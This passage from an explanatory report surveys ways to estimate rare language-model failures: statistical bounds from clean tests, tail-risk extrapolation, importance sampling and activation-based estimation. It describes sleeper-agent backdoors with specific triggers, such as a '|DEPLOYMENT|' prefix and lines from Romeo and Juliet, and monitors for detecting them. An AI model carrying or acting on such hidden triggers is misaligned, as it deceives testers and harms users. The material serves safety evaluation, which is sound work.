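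*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports narrower triggers. In one model, a prompt had to begin with "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method generated related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none activated the backdoor. In another, the request had to appear between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. These clues could point a person toward the triggers, but a tester who counted only successful attacks would have recorded none.

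*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes simple classifiers that don't look for the trigger, but use a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, they ranked harmful cases above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, even when their training examples had nothing to do with the trigger. Such a monitor could stop a backdoor in use, but a tester can't use it to find out beforehand whether a model has one.

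### Zero failures in n random tests

A tester who can't prove that no failure exists may still be able to show that failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs in some distribution. The chance that n independent random draws contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. If the true failure rate were higher than this, a run of n tests without a failure would have happened less than 5% of the time. So a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

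With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%, which is compatible with up to 300,000 failures in one billion deployment queries from the same distribution. A model that fails once in ten million queries would pass all 10,000 tests 99.9% of the time and then fail about 100 times in deployment. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion queries, the tester would need three billion clean tests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also makes the point that events too rare to appear in testing can become prominent once a model is in wide use.

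The exact formula is also useful for small samples. For example, the Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%.

The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled, and it does not establish whether a failing input exists. The model with the signature trigger would pass all three billion tests. The tester would correctly conclude that the model almost never fails on ordinary queries, but the holder of the secret key could still make it fail every time.

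The inputs that a gradient attack tries aren't random draws from the queries that users send, so an unsuccessful attack doesn't give a 3/n bound on the failure rate, however many inputs it tries. A successful attack also doesn't show that failures are common.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Random tests give more information if the tester records how close each query came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it. A query may have a probability of one in 10,000 and never cause a failure during the test. Their method has three steps:

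1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the share that matters in deployment, such as one query in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4. Along the line, the exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast for the riskiest query is then about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and about 1.7% among 100,000.

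Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Errors averaged a factor of about 50 on a logarithmic scale, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten.

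Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other harmful reply. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

Sampling enough replies to measure small probabilities takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce it by changing the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then correcting for the change:

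estimated risk = average of [ h(y) × p(y) / q(y) ]

Here the replies y are sampled from the altered model, and h(y) is 1 if y is harmful and 0 if not. The probabilities of y under the real and altered models are p(y) and q(y). A harmful reply that is 200 times as likely under the altered model as under the real one counts as 1/200 of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights.

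Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly affect how likely a model is to give a harmful reply. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was about one in a million. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about other wordings.

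*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method to the worst cases of AI agents. It points out that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during a test, which may be dangerous if they are severe. Extrapolation doesn't need to cause any failures.

Extrapolation assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that the tail continues in the same way beyond the data. Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and they tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. A backdoor would violate the second assumption. The elicitation probabilities of ordinary queries could fit a line closely even if the model had a trigger that works every time, so extrapolating from them would not reveal the trigger.

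### Estimating a probability from inside the model

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a model outputs a particular next token when its input is random text of a specified kind. Wu and Hilton used small transformers with one, two or four layers and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could use only 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

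Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling with gradients to choose input tokens, and one of these was adapted from GCG. Like red-teaming, both methods have to find inputs that produce the rare output. Two other methods used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding such inputs.

The better of these splits the model's final internal state on each sampled input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. Suppose the model outputs the rare token only when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large in one input out of 1,000. If the parts are independent, both are large in one input out of a million, so a sample of 65,536 inputs would probably contain none. But about 65 of those inputs have a large first part, and about 65 have a large second part. Combining them gives about 4,300 pairs that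 produce the token, out of 4.3 billion, which matches the true rate of one in a million. If the parts tend to be large together, the estimate is too low.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates overall, and extrapolation came second. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising because it could work where search is infeasible. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but we can easily estimate that hash's probability as about one in 2^256 by treating the output as random.

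In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) re-examined the same benchmark and found that the importance-sampling methods often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which turned the zeros into small positive numbers. Testers can't make that correction outside a benchmark because they don't know the true probabilities.

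Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the program keeps the internal states closest to producing the token and makes varied copies of them for the next step. The pairing method's estimates tended to be too high. The new method's estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from token to token. If underestimates are much more harmful than overestimates, the pairing method is the better choice. The new method also relies on an approximate model of which internal states are typical, and errors in that model caused some of its worst underestimates.

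*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no samples. It starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates approximately how each layer changes it. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples take, the method estimated probabilities near two in a million with an error below 30%, whereas sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

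These networks had random weights, however, and the method has no good guarantees for trained ones. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for a trained network, or one an adversary chose, will require a record of how its weights came about. In the loan example, only the dishonest company has that record.
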